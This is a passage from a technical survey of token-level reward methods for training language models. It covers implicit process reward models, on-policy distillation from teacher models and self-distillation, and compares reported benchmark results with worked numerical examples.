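Yuan and colleagues trained their reward models on about 33,000 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem and was also the starting point for every reward model. They tested the models as described earlier, by having each one pick one of several solutions to a MATH problem. The table shows how often the selected solution was correct on average. KTO is a loss for single responses marked as good or bad, and AutoPSV labels steps using a verifier that learned from final answers.

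| Reward model | Training labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM with DPO | Final answers | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM with cross-entropy | Final answers | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | Steps | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM with KTO | Final answers | 45.7 |
| AutoPSV | Steps | 45.7 |

The choice of loss mattered more than whether the labels were for steps or final answers. DPO beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points and cross-entropy beat it by 0.6, but KTO trailed it by 2.1. The cross-entropy model also did worse than a majority vote on the final answer. When Yuan and colleagues combined the two by adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, the cross-entropy model beat the vote and became the most accurate of the implicit PRMs.

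The clearest advantage of the implicit PRM is that it takes less computation to train. Collecting data and training took 38.8 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy model. (The paper's abstract presents this as a saving in training data.) Scoring takes more computation, though, because it also requires the reference model. Using an implicit PRM increased the total computing time for writing and selecting solutions by about 50% when a 7B model wrote them, and by 10% when a 70B model did.

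Yuan and colleagues also trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Average accuracy was 50.1% with the extra labels and 50.4% without them. They caution that the labels were noisy and that their training method may not have made the best use of them. The step scores could also have improved without raising accuracy, because the test measures only which finished solution the reward model selects.

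Learning to score solutions made some of the models much worse at writing them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the MATH problems before this training, but only 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy. In theory, a policy that is optimal for a reward based on correctness should solve more problems than its reference model. These models must therefore be far from the optimum, even though their log-ratios help rank solutions.

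### Updating the reward during reinforcement learning

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, uses an implicit PRM for reinforcement learning. An implicit PRM can keep learning as the policy changes, because it needs only the outcome of each rollout, which the checker already provides.

In PRIME, the policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each round of training then has five steps:

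1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a checker marks the final answers.
2. A filter removes problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The PRM and the reference model compute token rewards for the remaining solutions.
4. The PRM learns from the same solutions with the cross-entropy loss.
5. The policy learns from them with PPO's loss.

With no discount for later tokens, the advantage of the token at position t is

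(outcome − average outcome of the other solutions) + sum from t to the end of (token reward − baseline)

The baseline is the average token reward in the other solutions to the same problem. Because the second part adds up the rewards of all the remaining tokens, neighbouring tokens usually have similar advantages. According to Wang and colleagues, another method, PURE, was motivated by the objection that adding up process rewards can amplify their errors and let a policy exploit steps whose rewards are too high.

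Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four reinforcement learning algorithms. RLOO and GRPO compare a solution's outcome with the outcomes of other solutions to the same problem. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 training steps.

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only (%) | With PRIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
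| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

With RLOO, PRIME needed 40% as many steps as the run with outcome rewards alone to reach the same training reward. The abstract reports a gain of 15.1 points, but this compares the model after 592 steps of PRIME with the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning, so it includes improvement that outcome rewards alone could have produced.

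PRMs that were updated throughout training became better at distinguishing correct rollouts from incorrect ones, while a frozen PRM became worse. Starting the PRM from the fine-tuned model also worked better than starting it from a PRM already trained on 500,000 additional solutions by other models. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting from the fine-tuned model avoids a mismatch between the PRM's training data and the policy's own solutions. Using the current policy rather than the original fine-tuned model as the reference made little difference to the training reward.

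Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much of the gain comes from token-level credit. They added the PRM to REINFORCE in two ways. As a value model, it supplies a prefix score to subtract from the outcome. As a reward model, it supplies the token rewards from the current position onwards, whose sum is the score of the whole solution minus the prefix score. The two advantages are

- as a value model: outcome − q(prefix)
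- as a reward model: outcome + r(y) − q(prefix)

Using the PRM as a value model differs from using it as a reward model only by r(y), which is the same for every token in the solution. Average accuracy was 36.0% with outcome rewards alone, 36.6% with the PRM as a value model, and 37.8% with it as a reward model. Two thirds of the reward model's gain over outcome rewards alone therefore came from adding r(y). Differences this small may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that token-level credit was the main benefit.

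### Locating errors within a solution

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested whether implicit PRMs can find mistakes. They argue that the training of these models doesn't match their use, because training constrains only the total reward of a finished response, while process supervision relies on the scores of its prefixes.

Gao and colleagues tested the reward models on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which a reward model must find the first incorrect step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one. With Qwen3-0.6B, the standard implicit PRM averaged an F1 of 23.8 when they judged each step by the score of the whole prefix, as in Proposition 3.1, and 25.4 when they used only the tokens within the step. The table shows results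 for the second protocol, which gave higher averages for all the log-ratio models. Q-RM is the explicit token-level reward model described in the previous section, and the last column shows Gao and colleagues' own method.

| Base model | Implicit PRM | DPO | Q-RM | Prefix-value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
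| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The standard implicit PRM was much weaker than prefix-value learning on three of the four base models, but on Qwen3-8B the gap was only 3.4 points. The mismatch may not explain the whole gap, because sensitivity to wording could also lower the scores. The training solutions label their steps with actions such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", while ProcessBench solutions have a different format. When the models were used to choose among finished solutions in the training format, the standard implicit PRM was 3.0 points behind on Qwen3-0.6B and only 0.1 behind on Qwen3-8B.

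Prefix-value learning keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every prefix. The score after t tokens is the average token reward so far:

v(t) = (1/t) × β × ln(π(first t tokens) / π_ref(first t tokens))

The loss applies cross-entropy to v(t) at each position, using the final outcome as the label, and averages over the response. A margin also pushes the scores of prefixes from correct solutions above 5 and those from incorrect solutions below −5. Gao and colleagues set β to 10, much higher than the usual 0.05.

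A prefix from a correct solution may still contain a mistake that a later step corrects. Its label shows only that one continuation succeeded. Without the margin, and with enough unfiltered rollouts, the best fit for σ(v(t)) is the share of continuations that succeed. That share is the ordinary value under the policy that generated the rollouts, rather than an exponential average over the reference model's continuations. In the equation example, a prefix ending in "2x = 14" would score about 0.1. With the margin, the scores separate good prefixes from bad ones but no longer accurately estimate the probability of success.

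A log-ratio cannot represent every set of values. On an easy problem, every possible first token might lead to a correct answer 90% of the time, so σ(v) should be 0.9 for all of them. That would require every first token to become more probable, which is impossible. Gao and colleagues reduce this limitation by initially training on one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. During reinforcement learning, they add the log-odds of the policy's success rate on the problem to the score.

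On Qwen3-0.6B, changing the loss to improve error finding made solution selection worse. Giving earlier prefixes more weight in the loss raised the ProcessBench average from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered accuracy in selecting MATH solutions from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving later prefixes more weight lowered the ProcessBench average to 37.2 and raised selection accuracy to 46.5%. Good results on selecting finished solutions are therefore weak evidence that the step scores are accurate.

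Gao and colleagues also examined single tokens by taking 2,500 candidate next tokens from partial MATH solutions and having the policy complete each solution once. The prefix score predicted a correct answer with an AUC of 0.64. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct rollout scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The change in score at the candidate token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome.

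One rollout per token is a noisy test. If half the rollouts succeed and the true advantages have a standard deviation of 0.05, even exact advantages would correlate with the outcomes at only about 0.1. But Gao and colleagues accept that the one-token change does not faithfully estimate long-term success, and they use it only as a local training signal alongside the checker's outcome rewards.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, PRIME beat GRPO with outcome rewards alone by 0.7 and 0.9 points on the two Qwen models, but trailed it by 0.3 and 0.6 points on the two Llama models. Adding prefix-value rewards to GRPO raised the average score on all four models, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When the reward model was updated during training on Llama-3.2-1B without correcting for unequal numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts, its accuracy fell towards chance, and the policy did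 worse than with a frozen reward model.

### Rewards for whole turns

Token rewards may be too detailed for tasks with many actions. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose iStar, which gives one reward to each turn, including both the model's reasoning and its action. The process reward model (PRM) learns through DPO from pairs of better and worse attempts at a task. A turn's reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the PRM to its probability under the previous version of the policy. iStar compares this reward with those of other turns in the same group of attempts and adds the result to the advantage from the final outcome.

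Liu and colleagues compared turn rewards with token rewards in WebShop, where a model searches for and buys products on a simulated website, and in VisualSokoban, a puzzle game where it pushes boxes onto targets. The table shows success rates from one training run for each method.

| Rewards | WebShop (%) | VisualSokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Outcome and tokens | 82.0 | 89.1 |
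| Outcome and turns | 89.1 | 93.0 |

iStar's success rate on WebShop averaged 86.5% over three runs, compared with 81.5% for PRIME, so its advantage over token rewards is probably real but smaller than the single run suggests. In VisualSokoban, training with the game's own rewards for each move gave a success rate of 87.5%, and the learned turn rewards did better.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which increases when a method assigns separate credit to every token over many turns. Outcome labels barely constrain how credit is divided among the tokens within a turn. Summing the token rewards in each turn removes that division and keeps the differences between turns.

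The method also works on tasks with no definite right answer. In SOTOPIA, models pursue private goals in conversation and GPT-4o scores the results. In difficult scenarios, iStar scored 8.06 to GRPO's 7.92 when a model talked to itself, and 7.16 to 6.68 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%.

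## A teacher model's probabilities as a reward for each token

On-policy distillation takes its token rewards from a teacher model, so developers don't have to train a reward model. The method takes little compute and several AI laboratories use it, but its token reward measures only how the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token differ. A correct choice that the teacher would rarely make therefore gets a large penalty, and a mistake that both models make equally often gets none.

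### How the method works

The implementation by Thinking Machines Lab repeats four steps:

1. The student writes responses, and the program records the probability that the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads each response once and computes the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's to get the token's gap.
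4. The student learns from the responses with an ordinary reinforcement learning update, in which each token's gap takes the place of its advantage.

The teacher only scores the student's responses, which takes much less computation than generating them. Training can also use unfinished responses, because the gap between the teacher's and student's log probabilities for each token doesn't depend on how the response ends. Software that already has a KL penalty may need only a one-line change, replacing the reference model with the teacher.

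In older forms of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. That text covers few of the situations that the student's own mistakes create, so one early error can lead the student further and further from what it has learned. On-policy distillation avoids this by scoring the student's own text.

### Results at AI laboratories

Alibaba's Qwen team published an influential comparison in its 2025 Qwen3 technical report. The table shows the figures as Thinking Machines Lab quotes them. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

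| Training | AIME'24 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed text | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results for a tenth of the GPU hours, provided that a stronger teacher already exists.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this with Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with another model's answers brought the student to 60% on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% by further fine-tuning would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the count includes generating the training text. It based this estimate on extrapolating a trend to 2 million prompts, not on an actual run. *Rethinking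 On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats the result as independent confirmation that the method is efficient.

Fu, Huang and colleagues list the reports on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5 as further public examples of this or closely related training. Cui and colleagues add the DeepSeek and Kimi reports in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. Laboratories also use the method to merge several specialised teachers into one model.

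The method can transfer habits as well as ability. LMSYS (2026) used a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that reasons more briefly as the teacher for the base student, without any reward for correct answers. The student's reasoning became shorter while its performance held up.

### From the KL divergence to the gap

The gap comes from the KL divergence between student and teacher. At a given position in the text, this is

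KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = sum over all tokens a of π_S(a) × (ln π_S(a) − ln π_T(a))

where π_S is the student and π_T the teacher. Researchers call this the reverse KL because it averages over the student's tokens, while the forward KL averages over the teacher's.

Changing the student's parameters affects the formula in two places, the probability in front of the brackets and the logarithm inside them. The effect through the logarithm adds up to zero, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The direction that reduces the divergence fastest is therefore

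average over tokens a drawn from π_S of (ln π_T(a) − ln π_S(a)) × ∇ ln π_S(a)

where ∇ ln π_S(a) is the parameter change that raises the token's log-probability fastest. This is the usual reinforcement learning update with the gap as the advantage. A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the average, but one that is right on average.

The average gap is the negative of the KL divergence, so it is never positive. If most gaps are negative, as Cui and colleagues point out, training mainly lowers token probabilities, some by more than others.

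### A correct choice with a large penalty

Suppose the student is again solving 2x + 3 = 11 and is choosing the first word of its solution. "Subtract" leads to the usual method, and "Add" starts a mistake. "Halve" leads to x + 1.5 = 5.5, which is unusual but correct. The student reaches the right answer in 90% of rollouts after "Subtract" or "Halve" and in 10% after "Add".

| First word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Gap | Advantage |
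|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 0.600 | 0.900 | +0.405 | +0.24 |
| Add | 0.300 | 0.095 | −1.150 | −0.56 |
| Halve | 0.100 | 0.005 | −2.996 | +0.24 |

"Halve" is as good a choice as "Subtract", but the student's penalty each time it writes "Halve" is 2.6 times the penalty for the mistake. The teacher gives "Halve" a low probability because it seldom starts this way, not because the method often fails.

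Distillation still helps overall. If the student copies the teacher's probabilities exactly and continues as before, its success rate rises from 66% to 82%. All three gaps are then zero, although the student still writes "Add" 9.5% of the time. A gap of zero means that the models agree on a token's probability, whether or not the token is right.

In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model is asked how many ice cubes remain whole in a frying pan, and it does the arithmetic without considering that ice melts. The largest penalties fall on words that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it is predictable from the preceding text.

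### Three quantities called the reward

The reward in Cui and colleagues' narrower sense, the teacher's log-probability alone, comes from splitting the KL formula into two parts:

−KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = average of ln π_T(a) + entropy of π_S

Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the teacher's log-probability plus a bonus for spreading probability over many tokens. The best student in the example matches the teacher because of this bonus, and would always write "Subtract" without it.

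The gap also includes the student's own log-probability, so it changes during training even though the teacher stays fixed.

A third quantity compares the teacher with an earlier version of itself, such as the model before reinforcement learning. This is the implicit reward from preference training, with β equal to 1. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) connects it with distillation by introducing a reference model. For any reference, the same divergence can also be split as

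−KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = average of ln(π_T(a) / π_ref(a)) − KL(π_S ‖ π_ref)

The right-hand side is the usual reinforcement learning objective, a reward minus a KL penalty. Suppose the earlier teacher gave the three words probabilities of 0.800, 0.195 and 0.005.

| First word | Teacher's log-probability | Gap to the student | Log-ratio to the earlier teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | −0.105 | +0.405 | +0.118 |
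| Add | −2.354 | −1.150 | −0.719 |
| Halve | −5.298 | −2.996 | 0 |

Only the third quantity is higher for "Halve" than for "Add". The teacher rarely wrote "Halve" before its own training either, so the third quantity cancels out this tendency and measures what the training changed.

*Learning beyond Teacher* multiplies this reward by a factor λ. When λ is 1, the reference cancels and the method is ordinary distillation. When λ is larger, the best policy goes beyond the teacher in the direction that training moved the teacher. In the example, setting λ to 2 lowers the probability of "Add" from the teacher's 0.095 to 0.044. It also amplifies any other change from the teacher's training, such as a change in style.

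The paper reports that setting λ above 1 can improve results. A single student trained from several teachers of its own size, each specialised in one subject, outperformed all of them. With a larger teacher, using the teacher's earlier version as the reference improved results further. Later comparisons by other researchers are mixed. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, found that the method scored 4.2 points higher than ordinary distillation with one teacher and 6.3 points lower with another.

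### Effects on later text

Each token also affects the text that follows it. To minimise the KL divergence over whole responses, the update should therefore weight each token by the sum of its own gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities and the gaps at all later tokens. The usual update uses only the token's own gap and treats the text before it as given.

Suppose both models give two possible openings a probability of 0.5 each, so the gap is zero for each opening. After the first opening, the later gaps add up to −1 on average, and after the second they add up to −5. The full update would make the first opening more probable, but the per-token update leaves both probabilities unchanged.

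Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that including later tokens' rewards in each token's update is more correct mathematically, but found that it didn't improve results. One likely reason is noise, since the sum for an early token can contain thousands of terms. The updates with and without later rewards also have the same optimal policy if the student can match the teacher exactly in every situation. The choice matters more when a small student cannot match the teacher, because including later rewards would steer it towards text where it can.

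If the score also included later gaps, it would measure how closely the student will agree with the teacher later in the response. It still would not be an action value, because it would not measure whether the answer will be right.

### Style and substance

Fang and colleagues measured where the gap is large. Qwen3-1.7B generated eight answers to each of 1,024 mathematics questions, about 11.3 million tokens, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct was the teacher. The researchers used fixed rules to sort the tokens into categories. The average absolute gap was 1.226 for style tokens, such as discourse wording and formatting, and 0.347 for mathematical tokens, such as numbers and operators.

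A style token therefore gets 3.5 times the weight of a mathematical one. But the answers contained about 4.7 million mathematical tokens and only 0.6 million style tokens. Multiplying these counts by the averages suggests that mathematical tokens still receive about twice as much weight in total.

The boundary between style and reasoning is also uncertain. In *Finding the Evidence*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 200 problems with a different student and found that the 20% of tokens with the largest gaps carried about 80% of the total weight. Words that direct the reasoning, such as connectives and choices of strategy, had 1.62 times the average weight. Xiao and colleagues regard these words as real decisions, but some of them would count as style under Fang and colleagues' rules, so a large gap at "So" or "Alternatively" could reflect either style or reasoning.

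Xiao and colleagues also point to steps where the student confidently writes a wrong value. Methods that train only where the student is uncertain miss these tokens. Also training on tokens that are related to nearby decisions and have large gaps improved most results. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 31.3% to 34.2%, although training used only about 36% of the tokens.

Fang and colleagues replace the size of the gap with a weight that compares the current student with its own pretrained base model. The weight measures how much more or less probable a token has become, relative to the average token at that position. They use the teacher's gap only to check the weight's sign, and set the weight to zero if the two signs disagree. With the 4B teacher, their method averaged 52.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for ordinary distillation.

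This is a large gain, but a smaller emphasis on style may not explain it, because the ratio of style to mathematical weights fell only from 3.5 to 3.1 in the initial measurements. The student's changes since pretraining may be a useful signal in themselves, or the gain may come from dropping tokens where the two signals conflict.

### Early and late tokens

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested which parts of a response matter most in training, with Qwen3-0.6B as the student and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher. Training on only the first 30% of each response worked at least as well as training on all of it, while the student learned very little from the last 30% alone.

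The paper's explanation is that the teacher becomes less reliable as the student's text gets longer. When the teacher took over a solution early, it reached the right answer much more often than the student, but when it took over late, its accuracy fell almost to the student's level. Late in a solution, the teacher's probabilities therefore come from a model that would probably fail if it continued from that point.

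The end of a response may also contain fewer decisions, because by then the student has usually chosen its method and the final answer follows from the earlier text, as in the ice cube example. The experiment doesn't separate this possible effect from that of the teacher's lower accuracy.

The paper proposes giving each token less weight as the absolute gaps at earlier tokens add up. With Qwen3-4B as the student and a 30B teacher, this raised AIME 2025 accuracy after ten training steps from 42.4% to 49.3%, the 6.9-point gain reported in the abstract. By the end of training, the difference was only 1.7 points, so the main benefit was faster learning.

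### When the student improves and when it collapses

Cui and colleagues compared a successful distillation run with one that failed. In the successful run, the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was made by training the student's starting model with reinforcement learning. In the failed run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pair for which earlier work had reported failure. The table shows results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

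| Model | Accuracy (%) | Responses at the length limit (%) | Severe repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before JustRL distillation | 20.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Student after JustRL distillation | 37.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| JustRL teacher | 39.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Student before Qwen3-4B distillation | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after Qwen3-4B distillation | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

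The loss fell smoothly in both runs and showed no sign of the collapse, but the gaps showed signs of it even before training. Cui and colleagues ranked the initial student's responses by their average gap. With the JustRL teacher, responses with higher gaps were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct.

This may happen because any language model can predict the next word of a text that has begun to repeat itself. The gaps in the repeated part are then close to zero, so repetition raises the average for a student whose ordinary text has large negative gaps. If 1,000 ordinary tokens average −0.5 and 7,000 repeated tokens average −0.01, the whole response averages about −0.07.

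Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student's behaviour is probable under the teacher. This is true of the divergence for whole responses. The collapsed student reached the length limit in 99.4% of responses and its teacher in 2.1%. If both models sample under the same settings, this difference alone implies a divergence of at least 3.8 per response. But that is less than 0.0005 per token over 8,000 tokens, so two models can agree closely at each token and still write very different responses.

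Ignoring responses that reached the length limit reduced the damage. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about 10% of the responses contributed to training. The gain was 2.6 points with a 30B teacher but only 0.5 with an 8B one. Starting from a fine-tuned student that rarely repeated itself avoided the collapse and gave 16.4% accuracy, though this student was also stronger to begin with.

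Successful distillation made correct answers more frequent without enabling the student to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each AIME problem. When only the trained student had solved a problem, they sampled 768 more responses from the initial student and checked the solutions by hand. Whether the teacher was JustRL or a second model, no problem remained that only the trained student could solve. This fits a method that can only reweight text the student already writes, but more training or a different teacher might give a different result.

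### Limiting extreme gaps

A gap has no lower limit, so a few tokens that the teacher considers nearly impossible can dominate an update. Trust Region Policy Distillation (TOP-D), which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, use as a baseline, compares the student with a mixture of the two models instead of the teacher alone. If the teacher's share of the mixture is α, the reward is

ln(1 − α + α × exp(gap))

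With α at 0.3, the reward cannot fall below ln 0.7, or −0.357. In the equation example, the rewards become +0.140 for "Subtract", −0.229 for "Add" and −0.336 for "Halve". "Halve", the correct but unusual choice, still gets the largest penalty, but it is now only about 1.5 times the penalty for the mistake, "Add".

Zheng and colleagues distilled a 30B Qwen3 model into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 10.5% with the raw gap as the reward and 15.4% with TOP-D. They attribute the difference to TOP-D's limit on negative rewards, but TOP-D also adds the average of the later rewards to each token's reward and normalises the result differently. Their own method, which adjusts α for each batch and trains on each batch three times, reached 19.4%.

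### Adding a check of the final answer

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, keep only the positive gaps when the final answer is right and only the negative gaps when it is wrong. They set all other gaps to zero, which removed between 40% and 50% of the tokens throughout training.

In the equation example, "Halve" now gets a penalty only in the 10% of rollouts that fail. Its average reward rises from −2.996 to −0.300, while that of "Add" rises only from −1.150 to −1.035. "Add", the mistake, now gets the larger average penalty. But "Halve" can never get a positive reward, because its gap is negative.

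Lin and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B as the student and a version of the same model after reinforcement learning as the teacher. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 47.8% with ordinary distillation and 49.1% with the filter. When they reversed the filter, keeping only the gaps that conflict with the sign of the outcome, accuracy was 44.6%, still above the initial student's 42.0%. Agreement with the outcome therefore matters, but even the conflicting gaps seem to carry some useful information.

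### Weighting by the student's own advantage

A teacher may prefer a method that the student can't carry out reliably. Suppose a student tries coordinates in 90% of its attempts at a geometry problem and a short argument in the other 10%. It succeeds 70% of the time with coordinates but only 20% of the time with the short argument, so its overall success rate is 65%. The teacher uses the short argument 90% of the time and nearly always succeeds. Under the student's own policy, however, the short argument has an advantage of −0.45, while coordinates have an advantage of +0.05.

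Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, analyse one small update in cases like this. They study distillation with the forward KL, for which the ideal update mixes a little of the teacher's distribution into the student's. They prove that the average advantage of the updated student's choices is then

η / (1 + η) × (average advantage of the teacher's choices, if the student finishes the response)

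where η is the size of the update. The average on the right can be positive or negative, even if the teacher is much more successful than the student. In the geometry example it is −0.40, so an update with η at 0.1 lowers the student's success rate from 65% to 61%. With the reverse KL, the first effect of a small update depends on the average of gap times advantage, which can also have either sign.

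The theorem covers a single training step. With longer training, the student may also learn to complete the short argument, which would make up for the early decline. Adding an ordinary reward for correct answers does not always solve the problem. For any fixed weight on the distillation term, Sabbaghi and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the combined update still makes the student worse.

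They also took 512 of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, replaced the student's token with the teacher's most probable one at the position where the two models differed most, and let the student finish. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because any change of wording can alter a long solution, and the reported results include no comparison with neutral replacements. The test provides no evidence that the teacher's token is usually better for the student where the two models disagree most.

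Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation, multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by the token's advantage under the student. In the equation example, the weights are +0.216 for "Subtract", −0.053 for "Add" and +0.001 for "Halve". "Halve", the correct but unusual choice, no longer gets a penalty, but it gets almost no encouragement. With exact advantages and a small enough step, the update cannot lower the student's success rate.

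Exact advantages take a lot of computation, so Sabbaghi and colleagues instead compare the outcome of each finished response with the average outcome of other responses to the same problem. The resulting update is correct on average before they cap extreme probability ratios, but it is still impossible to tell from a single response which of its tokens were good.

With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher, the method reached 35.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 32.6% for reverse-KL distillation and 22.3% for reinforcement learning alone. On problems from the same source as the training data, it reached 78.4%, compared with 73.2% for the best alternative. On programming benchmarks, the method had the best first-attempt score on HumanEval, but ordinary distillation did slightly better on MultiPL-E, which covers several programming languages.

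## The same model with extra information as the source of token rewards

On-policy distillation needs a teacher better than the student, and developers of the strongest models may not have one. On-policy self-distillation uses the student as the teacher, gives it privileged context such as the correct answer, and takes the change in each token's log-probability that this context causes as the reward. If the context told the model only that the response will succeed, the reward would rank tokens by how much they improve the chance of success. But a written hint also changes which method and style the model prefers, and in some experiments the resulting score was unrelated to correctness.

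### How a model scores its own rollout

Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to a question, and a checker marks them and returns any output, such as a runtime error.
2. For each response, a program builds a longer prompt that contains the question and a correct response from the same batch, the checker's output, or both.
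3. The model reads its original response after this longer prompt and computes the probability of each token again.
4. An update moves the model's probabilities under the short prompt towards those under the long one.

The update is the same one derived in the previous section, except that the model's own recomputed probabilities replace the teacher's. In one example, the prompt asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback on the model's code is "Don't include n." Most of the token rewards are close to zero, and the negative ones fall on the part of the code that has to change.

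On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct response from the same batch, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%.

Token-level credit explains only part of this gain. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version that averages the token rewards in each response, so that every token gets the same reward. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO.

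SDPO also places each correct response in the long prompt as its own example solution. The model can then copy the response it is scoring, so almost every token that was uncertain becomes more probable and receives a positive reward, whether or not it helped. For correct responses, the score should therefore behave much like an outcome reward.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the teacher always had the student's latest parameters, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged, while a teacher frozen at the start of training gave 48.8%. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's token advantages are biased estimates if the goal is to maximise expected reward.

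### When the ratio measures credit correctly

Suppose we could collect every rollout that continues from a given position and separate the successes from the failures. We could then count how often each token came next in each group. By Bayes' rule,

P(token | success) = P(token) × P(success | token) / P(success)

and the same holds for failure. Dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives

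ln [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)] = log-odds of success after the token − log-odds of success before it

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of success is 0.5 before the token and 0.8 after it, the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the score is ln 4, or 1.386.

In the equation example, the chance of success is 0.66 before the choice, 0.9 after "8" and 0.1 after "14". The scores are +1.534 for "8" and −2.860 for "14". "So" scores exactly zero because it doesn't affect the outcome. The reward computed from the ratio before and after training was the same for "So" as for "8".

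The idea comes from Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, who proposed learning how probable each past action was, given the outcome that followed. Their identity compares this probability with the ordinary policy's, as SDPO does, instead of with the probability given failure. When rewards are 1 or 0, the ratio equals the action value divided by the value of the position:

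P(token | success) / P(token) = Q / V

The token's advantage is therefore V × (ratio − 1). For "8", the ratio is 0.9 / 0.66 = 1.364, so the advantage is 0.66 × 0.364 = +0.24, as calculated earlier.

The log-odds score ranks the tokens at one position correctly but distorts comparisons between positions. A token that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% scores 0.703, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% scores only 0.040. Even at a single position, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Nguyen and colleagues consider three tokens with action values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4. Moving probability from the middle token equally to the other two leaves the expected outcome unchanged but raises the expected score. They prove that the change in expected score is proportional to the change in expected outcome for every such shift only if the score equals a positive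 multiple of the action value plus a constant.

### What changes when a hint replaces the outcome

Self-distillation conditions the model on text added to the prompt, not on success, and everything in that text affects the model's output. In the previous section's example, a student could start solving 2x + 3 = 11 with "Subtract", "Add" or "Halve". Suppose the privileged context is a worked solution that begins by subtracting, and it changes the three probabilities to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01.

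| First word | Student's probability | Chance of success | Score if we condition on success | Score with the worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 0.600 | 0.9 | +0.310 | +0.460 |
| Add | 0.300 | 0.1 | −1.887 | −2.015 |
| Halve | 0.100 | 0.9 | +0.310 | −2.303 |

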